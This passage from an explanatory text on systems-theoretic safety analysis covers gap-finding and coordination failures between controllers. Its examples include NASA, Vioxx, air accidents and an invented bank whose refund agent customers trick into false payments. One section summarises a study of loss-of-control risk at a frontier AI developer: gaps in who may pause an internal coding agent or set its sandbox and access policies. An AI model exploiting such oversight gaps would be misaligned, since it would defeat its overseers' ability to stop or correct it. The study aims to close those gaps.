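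For anyone deciding whether to check for completeness, the specific gaps are better evidence than the totals. An engineer either has somewhere to complain about a warrant holder or doesn't, and NASA could have settled this by adding a few lines to its plan. The study can't show whether closing the gaps would have made the shuttle safer. NASA later moved the authority from the Chief Engineer to the directors of its centres, so the group analysed a structure that NASA didn't keep.

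### Responsibilities that exist only on paper

A gap analysis can also find no obvious gaps in a system that has already failed badly. Leveson describes one that Matthieu Couturier carried out on US drug safety after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Vioxx in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because of evidence that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A study by an FDA scientist linked the drug to more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths.

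Couturier traced each safety requirement to the organisations responsible for enforcing it and found no obvious omissions. Some requirements had several owners. For example, the FDA, drug companies and doctors were all responsible for watching for harmful effects.

The problem was how they carried out these responsibilities. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, or 11% of Merck's revenue, so the company had a strong financial reason to keep selling it. Doctors needed information about the drug that didn't come from Merck's sales representatives. In 2000 the FDA recommended an animal study of the drug's effects on the heart, but nobody did one.

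After finding an owner for every requirement, the analyst therefore also has to check whether each owner has the information, resources and incentives to meet it.

### A frontier AI developer, seen from outside

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (June 2026) applied STECA to a generic frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most advanced models. In their scenario, the company uses one of its own AI agents to write and edit its code, and the danger is that staff can no longer constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

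AI developers don't publish a concept of operations, so the researchers wrote one. They compiled it from the public safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and the requirements of California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. They also used STPA and a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which mainly produced findings about controls that act too late or weaken over time.

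They planned the STECA work in two passes. In the first, they built the control structure from companies' publications and the law. They labelled each element as explicitly stated, implied or absent, and did not guess at absent ones. In the second, they would compare the resulting requirements with outside research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reports, and mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Every "unknown" would become a specific disclosure request to the company.

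The researchers made one exception to the rule against guessing. When a practice was so common in the industry that nobody would conclude a company lacked it just because it wasn't mentioned, they assumed the company followed it. They then asked who configures it and who checks it. Otherwise, the list of gaps would have filled up with things that every company does but doesn't bother to write down.

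The resulting model had 15 controllers: five AI systems, four automated mechanisms and six human roles. Carlucci and colleagues recorded the controllers' control actions in a table of 21 rows and found about 50 items concerning completeness or consistency. Not all of these items were missing owners. Public descriptions of monitoring and access controls were fairly detailed, and the items there mostly concerned whether the controls were adequate, such as whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of code.

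The descriptions were much thinner on who makes policy and who coordinates. Four control actions had no named executor:

- Maintain the policy on which sensitive internal resources the model can reach.
- Assess catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of the model, and write quarterly summaries.
- Pause, restrict or reroute use of the model if confidence in it drops.
- Report safety incidents to the regulator.

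SB 53 requires the risk assessment and the incident reports. A company must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. But placing a legal duty on a company does not assign it to anyone inside the company. Staff facing a 24-hour deadline could lose much of that time working out who should send the report.

The researchers also could not identify who wrote the policy behind each of four mechanisms that limit the agent or check its work. These were access controls, a list of commands the agent may run without approval, automated tests of security-related code, and sandboxes, which are environments that limit what the agent can reach. Code reviewers look at individual changes, so many small exceptions could add up without anyone considering the total.

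Feedback channels were also missing from five of the 21 rows, including two for an executive-level safety officer. This officer decides how far to scale up the company's models and can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the researchers found no description of information that would show how those decisions turned out. Employees could report worrying behaviour by a model, but the documents described no channel for replying to them.

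The officer's power to authorise early use was also part of what Carlucci and colleagues call a "permissive/restrictive asymmetry". They found a named authority that could expand deployment but none that could contract it. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because their own table lists the same officer as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. What remains is that no named authority can pause or reroute a model that people are already using. The concept of operations states only that "the lab" has some capability to do so, which, like a policy that "the bank" will withdraw an agent's access, doesn't identify the unit responsible.

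Authorising a model and stopping one are different jobs, though whoever can authorise a deployment may well be able to end it too. The company can choose when to authorise a model, and the safety officer can wait for more evidence. But if a model in use starts causing trouble at night, someone has to know immediately that they are allowed to stop it and what will take over the work.

Carlucci and colleagues limit their findings to the public record. They don't claim that controls missing from it are also missing inside companies, since a company may have assigned an owner without disclosing it. The lack of disclosure still matters for controls required by law, because outsiders can't verify a control that nobody has publicly described.

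The combined model could also hide gaps at individual companies, because the generic developer has a control that one company describes even if another company has nothing like it. The researchers used a language model to help parse their concept of operations and check source material, then reviewed its output. Other analysts might well divide the material differently and get a number other than 50. The four unowned actions are easier to check, because each has its own row and a company could name the job responsible for it.

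### The refund agent's missing entries

An analyst inside the bank can ask people directly. The table applies the checks to five of the refund agent's control actions and adds a column for who maintains the rule behind each one. As before, the details are illustrative.

| Control action | Who has the job | Feedback they receive | Who maintains the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or refuse a claim | The agent | Customer's messages; account record | Nobody |
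| Raise the refund limit for a busy period | Product | Complaints closed; satisfaction scores | Product |
| Lower the limit afterwards | Nobody | None | Nobody |
| Withdraw the agent's access to the payment system | Security | Nothing that shows whether payments have stopped | Security |
| Stop refunds during a fraud | Unclear: product or security | Nothing that shows the fraud | Nobody |

The unowned action is lowering the refund limit after a busy period. Suppose the product team raised the limit from £40 to £60 for Christmas, when the staff who handle larger claims had too much work. The bank's policy specifies who may raise the limit but not who should lower it. The product team could lower it, but nobody has been assigned the task, and higher refunds have only improved the satisfaction scores. If each false claim is for the maximum, forty false claims a day now cost £2,400 instead of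 £1,600. The AI developer has the same asymmetry on a larger scale.

No unit owns the rule that determines what counts as evidence that the bank promised a refund. The product team copied it from a manual that told call-centre staff to honour promises made by phone. The rule worked well there because staff could check the phone records before paying, but the agent can't see those records. The model risk team tested whether the agent followed the rule, and it did. The product team regards the rule as bank policy, so nobody there thinks of changing it.

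The agent could keep paying refunds through its second account because security doesn't get the feedback it needs to notice. When security withdraws access, it receives confirmation that the account it knows about no longer works. But it doesn't receive a count of refunds still going out, so it can't tell an incomplete shutdown from a complete one.

The entry for stopping refunds during a fraud is harder to fill in, because two of the bank's documents could cover it. The RACI chart makes product responsible for stopping "misuse" of the agent, while security's incident policy covers "attacks", and nobody has decided which term applies to a customer who lies about a phone call. Each document looks complete by itself, so the analyst finds the gap only by tracing one constraint through both.

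Some blanks will turn out to be harmless. Perhaps none of the bank's policies for the agent mention a record of payments, but every bank keeps one, so the analyst can assume it exists and ask who reads it. In this case the finance department checks that the payments add up, which they do, but nobody compares them with the phone records.

The analyst should also check each remaining blank with the units before reporting it, in case someone has been doing the job without a written instruction. Asking the units separately is best. If the heads of all three are in the same room, they may well agree on an owner within a few minutes, and the analyst will record a new arrangement as if it already existed.

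## Identifying unsafe actions and unsafe combinations

Once the units have confirmed which entries are really blank, the analyst can start the third step of STPA and ask when each control action would be unsafe. Each answer has five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the control action, the context that makes it unsafe, and the hazard it leads to. Together they form a sentence, such as "Security withdraws the agent's access to the payment system when staff are not ready to take over claims", followed by the hazard's number.

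### One unit at a time

The table gives example entries for every controller in the refund agent's control structure. The hazards are paying refunds the bank does not owe (H-1), withholding refunds it does owe (H-2), disclosing account details to the wrong person (H-3), and leaving customers with no working way to claim (H-4).

| Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
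| Senior management | Does not give | Assignment of duties | Two policies could each cover the same fraud | H-1 |
| Model risk | Gives | Approval | The agent cannot see the phone records that would confirm a promise | H-1 |
| Model risk | Does not give | Suspension of approval | The agent no longer behaves as it did in testing | H-1, H-2 |
| Product | Keeps up too long | Higher refund limit | The busy period is over and staff can handle larger claims again | H-1 |
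| Product | Gives too early | Restoration of refunds | Nobody has changed the instructions that customers exploited | H-1 |
| Product | Does not give | Change to the agent's instructions | The agent reads out account details to anyone who knows the customer's name | H-3 |
| Security | Gives | Withdrawal of access | Staff are not ready to take over claims | H-4 |
| Security | Stops too soon | Withdrawal of access | The phone-call trick still works | H-1 |
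| Model supplier | Gives | New version of the model | The bank has not tested it | H-1, H-2 |
| The agent | Gives | Payment | The only evidence is the customer's description of a call | H-1 |
| The agent | Does not give | Payment | The phone records show that staff promised the refund | H-2 |

Every entry needs a hazard, or analysts could fill the table with bad habits that harm nobody. The two security entries show that security can cause harm by withdrawing access or by restoring it, so "withdraw access sooner and for longer" would be a poor conclusion.

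The full table would be long. The refund agent's control structure has 17 control actions, and checking each against the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) makes 68 questions, some with several dangerous contexts. Boeing flight-test engineers saw the value of STPA, but *Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain* (Wijayratne, 2024) reports that "each time developing the UCAs felt grueling". The engineers turned to timing diagrams and to software that generates the entries.

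Some of the 68 questions don't apply. Questions about duration don't suit a one-off action such as model risk's approval. In *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024), analysts ask whether an action comes too early or too late only in contexts where timing matters.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies this step to data scientists, treating them as controllers when they modify language models that can call other software. It examines whether each change could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The paper reports that language models are effective at working through this list, though people still have to review the results and decide what to change.

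### What these entries miss

Each entry in the table has only one controller. Suppose that security notices the fraud and withdraws the agent's access to the payment system. An hour later, product finds customers waiting for refunds and restores the agent's access. Each action is sensible on its own, because security is preventing false refunds and product is making sure that customers can claim. But together they leave the agent able to use the payment system while the trick still works.

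A careful analyst could catch this with ordinary STPA by including security's action in the context: "Product restores refunds when security has suspended them because of fraud." The fourth step offers another chance, since *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes conflicting control actions and missing or wrong communication with another controller among the causes to consider. But working through the four types of unsafe action does not require the analyst to consider every other unit's actions, so finding the combination depends on someone thinking of it.

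An MIT master's thesis, *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014), made the search for conflicts between controllers more systematic by using the results of an ordinary STPA. In three driver-assistance systems meant for the same car, the method found conflicts that would have stopped them from working properly on the road. A search for conflicts wouldn't be enough at the bank, though, because the agent still makes the payment when three units all leave the fraud to one another, and those units are not in conflict.

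### STPA-Teaming

Andrew Kopeikin developed STPA-Teaming at MIT to deal with conflicts and shared omissions. It came out of aviation, where designers want machines to work with people and with one another more like crew members. With a conventional autopilot, the pilot sets a goal, supervises and steps in when necessary. Crew members also change roles, hand over tasks and help one another keep track of what is happening, which makes their work harder to analyse.

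Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, laid the groundwork by classifying 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems. They used seven features:

- whether the controllers are people or machines
- whether one outranks the other
- whether they are cooperating or working against each other
- which controllers can reach one another
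- how they exchange information, if at all
- how fixed their roles are
- whether designers planned for them to work together or they simply "meet in the field"

They also defined nine ways controllers collaborate, which help explain why unsafe combinations occur. In their sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than systems already in use. They caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

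The last of the seven features is probably the most important for the bank. The product team wrote a procedure for restoring a broken service, and the security team wrote one for dealing with a suspected attack. Nobody tested the two together before the agent went live.

Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), a doctoral thesis, turned this groundwork into a method of hazard analysis. Its main change to the third step is that an entry covers what all the controllers do, so that the analyst looks for unsafe combinations as well as unsafe actions. The search covers four kinds of trouble with authority, and all four exist at the bank:

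- An authority gap means that no unit may act. No unit may change the rule on what counts as evidence of a promised refund, because none owns it.
- An authority overlap means that several units may act. Security and product can both restore the agent's access.
- In an authority transfer, authority passes from one unit to another. Security takes charge of the refund tool during an incident and hands it back to product afterwards.
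- An authority mismatch means that a unit's authority does not fit its responsibility. Bank policy relies on model risk to suspend an unsafe agent, but model risk has no switch and must ask product.

None of these is necessarily dangerous. An overlap can be useful, for example if it lets security suspend refunds on a night when nobody from product is on duty. New technology can also create a mismatch. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes electric aircraft whose increasingly autonomous systems have non-traditional roles. A change like that could easily leave a person responsible for a decision that a machine now makes.

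### Counting the combinations

Kopeikin and colleagues start with two controllers that share a process and can each give the same two actions. Each controller may or may not give each action, so there are 16 possible combinations. They list each combination in its own row, and the analyst looks for a context in which it would lead to a hazard.

The 16 combinations also fit in a grid. At the invented bank, security and product can each suspend or restore the refund tool, which lets the agent pay refunds. In this context, the tool is on and customers are using the phone-call trick. Either unit can override the other's suspension by restoring the tool.

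| | Product does neither | Product only restores | Product only suspends | Product does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security does neither | False refunds continue | False refunds continue | Refunds stop | Depends on the order |
| Security only restores | False refunds continue | False refunds continue | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |
| Security only suspends | Refunds stop | Depends on the order | Refunds stop | Depends on the order |
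| Security does both | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |

The grid assumes that a suspension works, so it leaves problems like the agent's second account to the fourth step of STPA.

N controllers with M actions each have N × M yes-or-no choices, which gives 2^(N×M) combinations. If the bank gave model risk its own switch for the refund tool, this would fix the mismatch, but three units could then suspend or restore the tool, and the number of combinations would rise from 16 to 2^6, or 64. If all three could also lower the refund limit, there would be 2^9, or 512. If only product could lower it, there would be seven choices and 128 combinations.

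These figures apply to only one context. Once the bank has fixed the agent's instructions, leaving the tool off becomes the danger, because customers still need their refunds. The analyst would have to go through all 64 combinations again for that new context.

### Asking first whether any unit acts

Kopeikin's thesis manages this growth with an algorithm that uses abstraction, leaving out some detail at first, and automates part of the search. An analyst at the bank can apply the same abstraction by hand, first asking whether any unit suspends the tool and whether any unit restores it, but not which unit does so. The 64 combinations then fall into four groups.

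| Does any unit suspend? | Does any unit restore? | Combinations | Result while the trick works | Does it need expanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | False refunds continue | No, because there is only one combination |
| No | Yes | 7 | False refunds continue | No, because the tool was already on |
| Yes | No | 7 | False refunds stop, but customers may be unable to claim | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 49 | Depends on which units act and in what order | Yes |

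Three units can each suspend or not, which gives eight possibilities, and in seven of them at least one unit suspends. The same is true of restoring, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 combinations in which at least one unit suspends and at least one unit restores.

The analyst does not need to expand a group, even a dangerous one, if the answer is the same whichever units act. For example, when no unit suspends the tool, the agent keeps paying false refunds regardless of who presses "restore", so the analyst can record the danger once.

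When at least one unit suspends the refund tool and none restores it, the combination's safety depends on whether product is among the units suspending it. Product manages the queue of claims and can send them to staff when it suspends the tool. If model risk or security acts without product, the agent may keep telling customers that it will pay them when it can't. Product is absent from three of the seven combinations, which lead to this requirement: "Whichever unit suspends the refund tool, customers' claims must go to staff who can pay them."

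The group of 49 takes more work. In three of its combinations, one unit alone suspends and restores the tool, which the ordinary table of unsafe actions already covers. In each of the other 46, at least one unit suspends the tool and a different unit restores it. There are six ways to choose those two units, such as security suspending and product restoring, so the analyst can start with those cases.

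Stopping at those six would be risky. Leveson and Thomas write that older methods of hazard analysis assume interactions can be examined in pairs, and they warn that this assumption often fails in complex systems. After studying each pair, the analyst should ask whether anything else the units might do would change the answer.

Grouping helps most when there are many units, because the number of groups, 2^M, depends only on the number of actions. A fourth unit with the same two actions would raise the number of combinations from 64 to 256, but there would still be four groups. A third action for three units would give 512 combinations but only eight groups. However, the analyst might put a combination in a group where it doesn't belong. For example, if restoring the tool also reset the refund limit to its Christmas level, restoring a tool that was already on would matter.

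### When the order matters

Most cells in the grid depend on the order of events. Kopeikin and colleagues record that order in a second table, in which an action has a start and an end. A suspension starts when a unit turns the refund tool off and ends when the same unit lifts the suspension. Restoration takes time too, because the bank turns the tool back on for a few customers first and then for everyone.

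For two controllers and two actions, their table has eight rows. Each row places the start or end of an action by one controller before the start or end of the other action by the other controller. With product going first, the illustrative entries for the bank are:

| Product first | Security afterwards | When this order is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts suspending | Starts restoring | Security overrides a suspension it does not know about while the trick still works | H-1 |
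| Starts suspending | Finishes restoring | The last stage of security's work undoes product's suspension while the trick still works | H-1 |
| Ends its suspension | Starts restoring | Product tells customers the service is back, but the agent cannot pay anyone | H-2 |
| Ends its suspension | Finishes restoring | Product tells customers the service is back, but the agent can pay only some of them | H-2 |
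| Starts restoring | Starts suspending | Product carries on and undoes security's suspension while the trick still works | H-1 |
| Starts restoring | Ends its suspension | Some customers can use the trick before security has finished checking the agent | H-1 |
| Finishes restoring | Starts suspending | The staff who were handling claims have gone back to other work | H-4 |
| Finishes restoring | Ends its suspension | Every customer can use the trick while security's records show that refunds are off | H-1 |

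The analyst needs another table for the orders in which security goes first. With three units there are six such tables, with 48 orders in total. Many will be harmless, and the analyst can strike those out quickly. For example, if a new fraud begins after product has finished restoring refunds, security should start a suspension, provided that staff can take over the claims.

### Turning combinations into requirements

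Three of the combinations show how an analyst turns a table entry into a written safety requirement. All three lead to H-1, in which the bank pays refunds it does not owe.

In the simplest unsafe combination, no unit suspends the tool. The full entry is "Model risk does not suspend the refund tool, product does not suspend it and security does not suspend it while customers are using the phone-call trick."

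An ordinary STPA would record three separate omissions here. Reversing each of them would require every unit to suspend the tool, which is more than the bank needs, and three suspensions would be harder to lift than one. Reversing the combination gives a weaker requirement, that at least one unit must suspend the tool. But the bank could adopt this and change nothing, because each unit already believes that another will act. The analyst therefore writes: "When customers are deceiving the agent into paying refunds, one named unit must suspend the refund tool unless it has confirmed that another unit has done so."

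The requirement does not yet name a unit, because none of the three gets information that would reveal the fraud. The bank should choose one after the analyst works out why each unit fails to act, and it will also need to set a deadline.

Next, suppose that security suspends the refund tool and product restores it while the trick still works. The requirement has to cover only this dangerous case: "No unit may restore the refund tool while another unit's suspension is in force." If the bank banned product from ever restoring the tool, customers would be left without refunds whenever the service broke.

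But an overcautious unit could then keep refunds off indefinitely. Senior management can settle disputes between the units, but this usually takes two weeks, so the bank would need a quicker way to appeal. The earlier requirement to send claims to staff also helps, because product has much less reason to override security if customers are still getting their money.

In the last of the three, product starts restoring before security has ended its suspension. The rule against restoring during another unit's suspension prevents this only if both units agree on when a suspension ends. Suppose product rewrites the agent's instructions overnight and security replies at nine in the morning that the new version "looks fine". Product takes this as permission and starts turning refunds back on. Security meant only that it was ready to begin testing, which it finishes at noon. If the trick still works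 and false claims arrive evenly through the day, the bank could lose £300 to five false refunds in those three hours.

Here the units agree about what should happen and differ only about when, so the requirement must specify an event both can recognise: "Product must not start restoring the refund tool until security has recorded the end of its suspension and product has received that record." The bank would need matching requirements for the other pairs of units.

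The analyst should then go through the combinations again, because the new requirements change what the units can do. Suppose product and security have both suspended the tool. Product lifts its suspension, relying on security's to keep refunds off, and at the same moment security lifts its own, relying on product's. Both have followed the rules, but refunds are on again and nobody has checked whether the trick still works. Studying only one unit's suspension and the other's restoration would miss this, because the danger arises when both units suspend the tool and both lift their suspensions. The analyst should therefore add a requirement: "A unit must not end its suspension until it has confirmed that the reason for it no longer applies, even if another suspension is in force."

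### The aircraft-teaming case study

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and reports that it revealed causal factors missing from an earlier hazard analysis of the same system.

Kopeikin and colleagues give an example of what ordinary STPA can find in a system of this kind. Software that controls a fleet of uncrewed aircraft proposes a plan, and a human operator approves it. The operator might approve the plan too late for it to serve the mission, possibly because the software updates the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. Analysts found this problem between two controllers without looking for unsafe combinations, so the benefit of STPA-Teaming should be that such discoveries depend less on luck or experience.

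The case study gives some support for that. But a second analysis of any system is likely to find something the first missed, whatever the method, and here the method's inventor did the analysis. A stronger test would give the same system to several teams of similar experience, with some using STPA-Teaming and others using ordinary STPA for the same number of hours.

In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), Bishop applied ordinary STPA and STPA-Teaming to a planned system for sending data between aircraft by laser. The link needs a clear line of sight and precise pointing, so the aircraft must coordinate closely as they move. Bishop found that poor coordination could break the link, as could component failures and unsafe decisions by a single controller. This shows that someone other than Kopeikin can use STPA-Teaming, although Leveson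 supervised both theses.

Both applications were to aircraft, where designers can specify exactly what each controller is able to do. An analyst at a bank has to work this out from policies, permissions and interviews, and one overlooked permission can put a combination in the wrong group. If the analyst didn't know that two product engineers could override security, the entry for security suspending and product restoring would wrongly read "Refunds stop".

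## Explaining how coordination between units could fail

"Security suspends the refund tool and product restores it while the phone-call trick still works" describes a danger without explaining it. In STPA's fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios to explain why two competent units might together produce an outcome that nobody at the bank wants. People often run out of ideas at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck. For problems between units, an analyst can also draw on past accidents and two coordination checklists by other researchers.

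### Accidents at boundaries and overlaps

Leveson finds that coordination often breaks down in boundary areas, where one controller's responsibility ends and another's begins. In the Milstar loss, for example, the managers with authority over all the groups that shared the testing were too distant to notice what the tests left out.

In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the crews were experienced, and a radar aircraft was there to track all the aircraft. But an Army base controlled the helicopters while an Air Force base controlled everything else in that airspace, and the two had trouble communicating. The helicopters normally flew only at the edges of the zone, where procedures were vague. As with Milstar, the lowest level of authority over both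 units was far above the people involved.

The written plan was out of date too. In July 1991 the task force's commander set out who reported to whom, and two months later a superior changed the structure. Investigators in 1994 found no evidence that anyone had updated the plan to match. An analyst at a bank has the same reason to doubt any policy older than the last reorganisation.

Coordination also breaks down in overlap areas, where two controllers have to cooperate on one function or both influence the same object. In the Black Hawk accident, a surveillance officer on the radar aircraft thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel. The controller for the area to the north thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too, and acted on that belief.

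Where responsibilities overlap, a very small omission can contribute to an accident. As an Airbus A320 approached Bangalore, one pilot disconnected his flight director, an instrument that shows pilots how to steer, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. With both off, the autothrottle would have controlled the airspeed, as recommended for an approach. But the copilot's was still on, so selecting a lower altitude put the aircraft into a different mode, which contributed to its crash short of the runway.

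Two sound instructions can also be unsafe in combination. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting advice. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

It's harder to say how common such accidents are. Leveson cites Leplat's report of a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of "co-activity", although these were a small share of all areas of activity. This suggests that shared work is unusually risky, but the shared areas might also have been where the most dangerous work took place. There is also no reason to expect the same percentage in other industries, such as banking.

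### Why better messages are not enough

The German collision happened even though each crew received an instruction and followed it. The crews needed a common rule about which instruction to follow when the two conflicted. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) state the general point as "Coordination ≠ communication" in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*.

Kip Johnson developed STPA-Coordination at MIT. In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson (2017) observes that when decision makers depend on one another, safety depends partly on how they coordinate. Existing methods of safety analysis gave little guidance on examining this. STPA-Coordination adds steps to STPA in which the analyst asks how coordination could lead to unsafe control. To guide those steps, Johnson provides four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination,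 including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), a paper on teamwork between people and with machines, explains how some of these elements depend on one another. People who work together need to predict what the others will do, and they can do so because they have common ground, meaning relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share. They also rely on a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to support coordination and prevent it from breaking down. Under the compact, they align their goals to some degree, and all help build common ground and repair it when necessary.

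An analyst could turn the four elements into questions about the refund tool:

| Element | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Authority | When security asks product to leave the refund tool off, is that an order? |
| Communication | Does the message reach the people who can restore the tool before they restore it? |
| Predictability | Could security have foreseen what product does when refunds stop? |
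| Common understanding | Do the two units mean the same thing by "fixed"? |

The question about "fixed" shows how units can communicate constantly and still fail to coordinate. Suppose the product unit calls the agent fixed when it can pay refunds again, and the security unit calls it fixed when customers can no longer trick it. The two units could exchange a dozen messages about getting the agent fixed, and agree with all of them, without noticing that they mean different things by the word.

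### Kopeikin's nine dynamics

The second checklist comes from the work behind STPA-Teaming. It lists nine ways of collaborating, which Kopeikin and colleagues call "dynamics". The analyst uses them to look for reasons an unsafe combination might occur. The table explains each dynamic in plain terms and adds an illustrative example.

| Dynamic | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers deal with each other directly | Security tells product that it has suspended refunds |
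| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers help one another complete a control loop | Security stops payments, and finance tells it whether any are still going out |
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent | Both units record the tool as suspended, not broken |
| Shared authority | Several controllers may act on the same process | Security and product can both restore the tool |
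| Transfer of authority | One controller passes authority to another | Security returns the tool to product after an incident |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes with the situation | Product may restore the tool after an outage but not during a fraud |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who outranks whom changes | In a declared emergency, security's incident lead can overrule the head of product |
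| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave the group | A drone with a low battery leaves the swarm |
| Dynamic connectivity | Which controllers can reach one another changes | Two aircraft lose radio contact |

The first seven apply to departments without much adjustment. Dynamic membership and dynamic connectivity mainly concern vehicles, which can drop out of a group or out of radio range at any moment. Departments don't usually come and go during an incident. But a bank can have a weaker version of the problem, because the people who can make a decision may be asleep during a night-time incident, so an analyst should at least ask who is reachable at night.

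Johnson's common understanding and Kopeikin's cognitive alignment overlap substantially, so working through both lists in full will produce some duplicates. Kopeikin's list is particularly helpful for arrangements that change. An analyst who draws the control structure during routine operation will record who is in charge at that time, and four of the nine dynamics prompt the analyst to ask when that changes.

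### Six explanations for one combination

Kopeikin and colleagues derive loss scenarios from an unsafe combination in four stages. The analyst first reasons about how control might be working inside the group of controllers, then looks for causes within that internal control, and then for causes that involve the nine dynamics. The last stage, which is much the same as in ordinary STPA, covers causes outside the controllers, such as a command that never arrives, faulty feedback, or a process that behaves unexpectedly.

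For the refund tool, the analysis can start with what product staff know when they restore it. They might not know about the suspension, or they might know about it but think the danger has passed. They might know that the trick still works and restore the tool anyway. It is also possible that nobody in product made a decision. Each possibility leads to at least one scenario, and the details below are illustrative.

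Suppose first that security withdraws the agent's access to the payment system without product knowing. Product's status page displays "payments unavailable", as it would in an outage, so the engineer on call follows the outage procedure and restores access ten minutes later. The units have inconsistent process models, since security thinks the tool is suspended and product thinks it is broken. The analyst still has to ask why the page doesn't distinguish a suspension from an outage. Product built the page before security had the power to suspend an agent, when only an outage could stop payments.

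Product might know about the suspension but think the danger has passed because of a handover that nobody acknowledged. On Wednesday, security asks product to test whether the trick still works and records the request in a ticket, which joins a queue that product reviews on Mondays. Security stops testing the agent because it believes product has taken over. Product notices that security has gone quiet, assumes the incident is over, and restores refunds first thing on Thursday. By the time someone opens the ticket on Monday morning, four days of false refunds have cost the bank £9,600. Security could have discovered the problem, but its ticket system confirms only that a request has reached the queue, and security mistakes this for acceptance.

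Product could also reach the same false belief because feedback goes to the wrong unit. While refunds are off, staff check claims against the phone records and find that in 40 of 50 cases the call never took place. They send this result to model risk, because bank policy treats information about bad claims as evidence of the model's performance. Model risk puts it in the monthly report. Product sees only 50 people waiting for money and hears nothing more about fraud, so it concludes that the fraudsters have given up. The information is accurate and staff send it promptly, but to a unit that usually takes three weeks to act and has no switch for the tool.

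In other scenarios, the product unit understands the situation. The head of product has a target of settling 95% of claims within a day, while the head of security has a target of containing every fraud. The head of product reads security's message, accepts that the trick still works, and restores the tool on the defensible calculation that forty false refunds would do less harm than several hundred late ones. Each unit follows its own target because the bank has never decided how much fraud it will tolerate to keep refunds on time, and senior management usually takes two weeks to settle a dispute.

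Or the head of product might not realise that security is giving an order. The message reads, "Please keep refunds off until we've finished." The head of product gets several polite requests like it every week from units that have no authority over the refund service, and assumes this is another. When the queue of claims gets long enough, product restores the tool. The bank's policy lets security suspend refunds but doesn't specify whether anyone else may lift the suspension.

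The agent's access may also have been restored without anyone deciding to restore it. Suppose product once installed a program that checks the connection to the payment system every five minutes and repairs it if it is down. Security withdraws the agent's access, the program issues new access, and the agent is making payments again before security has finished writing to product. Product's staff truthfully say that they haven't touched the refund tool. This scenario also reveals a mistake in the control structure, because the analyst left out the program, which is a controller.

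The table matches each scenario with the closest entries on the two checklists and shows whether a clear message from security to product would have helped.

| Scenario | Johnson's element | Kopeikin's dynamic | Would a clear message prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspension looks like an outage | Common understanding | Cognitive alignment | Yes, if the engineer on call reads it in time |
| Nobody acknowledges the handover | Communication | Transfer of authority | Only if product confirms that it has taken the job |
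| The phone-record checks go to model risk | Communication | Mutually closing control loops | No, because security doesn't have the results either |
| The units' targets conflict | Common understanding | None directly | No, because product already knows |
| Product reads an order as a request | Authority | Dynamic authority | Only if product accepts that security can give the order |
| A program restores access | Predictability | Shared authority | No, because the program doesn't read messages |

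Better communication between security and product would change nothing in three of the six scenarios, although somebody would probably recommend it after a real incident of this kind.

The conflict over targets is hard to place because none of the nine dynamics is about what controllers want, so an analyst who used only that list might miss it. Kopeikin and colleagues cover motives separately, in their seven features of an interaction, where controllers can be cooperative, adversarial or in between, with "mixed motives". Two departments of the same bank will usually have mixed motives, because neither wants the other to fail but their managers are responsible for meeting different targets.

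The analysis looks ahead, and several scenarios could happen at different times, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which one is true. Some will turn out to be impossible and can be removed. For example, if the bank has no program that repairs the connection, one conversation with an engineer is enough to rule out the scenario that depends on it. The rest stay in, even if people find them embarrassing. The head of product may well object to the scenario about targets, and the analyst should first ask whether the targets are real, then whether anyone would act on them.

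Scenarios can also occur together. For example, the program might restore access on Wednesday evening while the request to test the agent is still unread in the queue. The false refunds would then resume, and each unit would have a reason not to check for them.

### Tests on aircraft, missiles and drones

All the tests described here come from military and aviation systems. Applying the methods to company departments is an inference that the tests were not designed to support.

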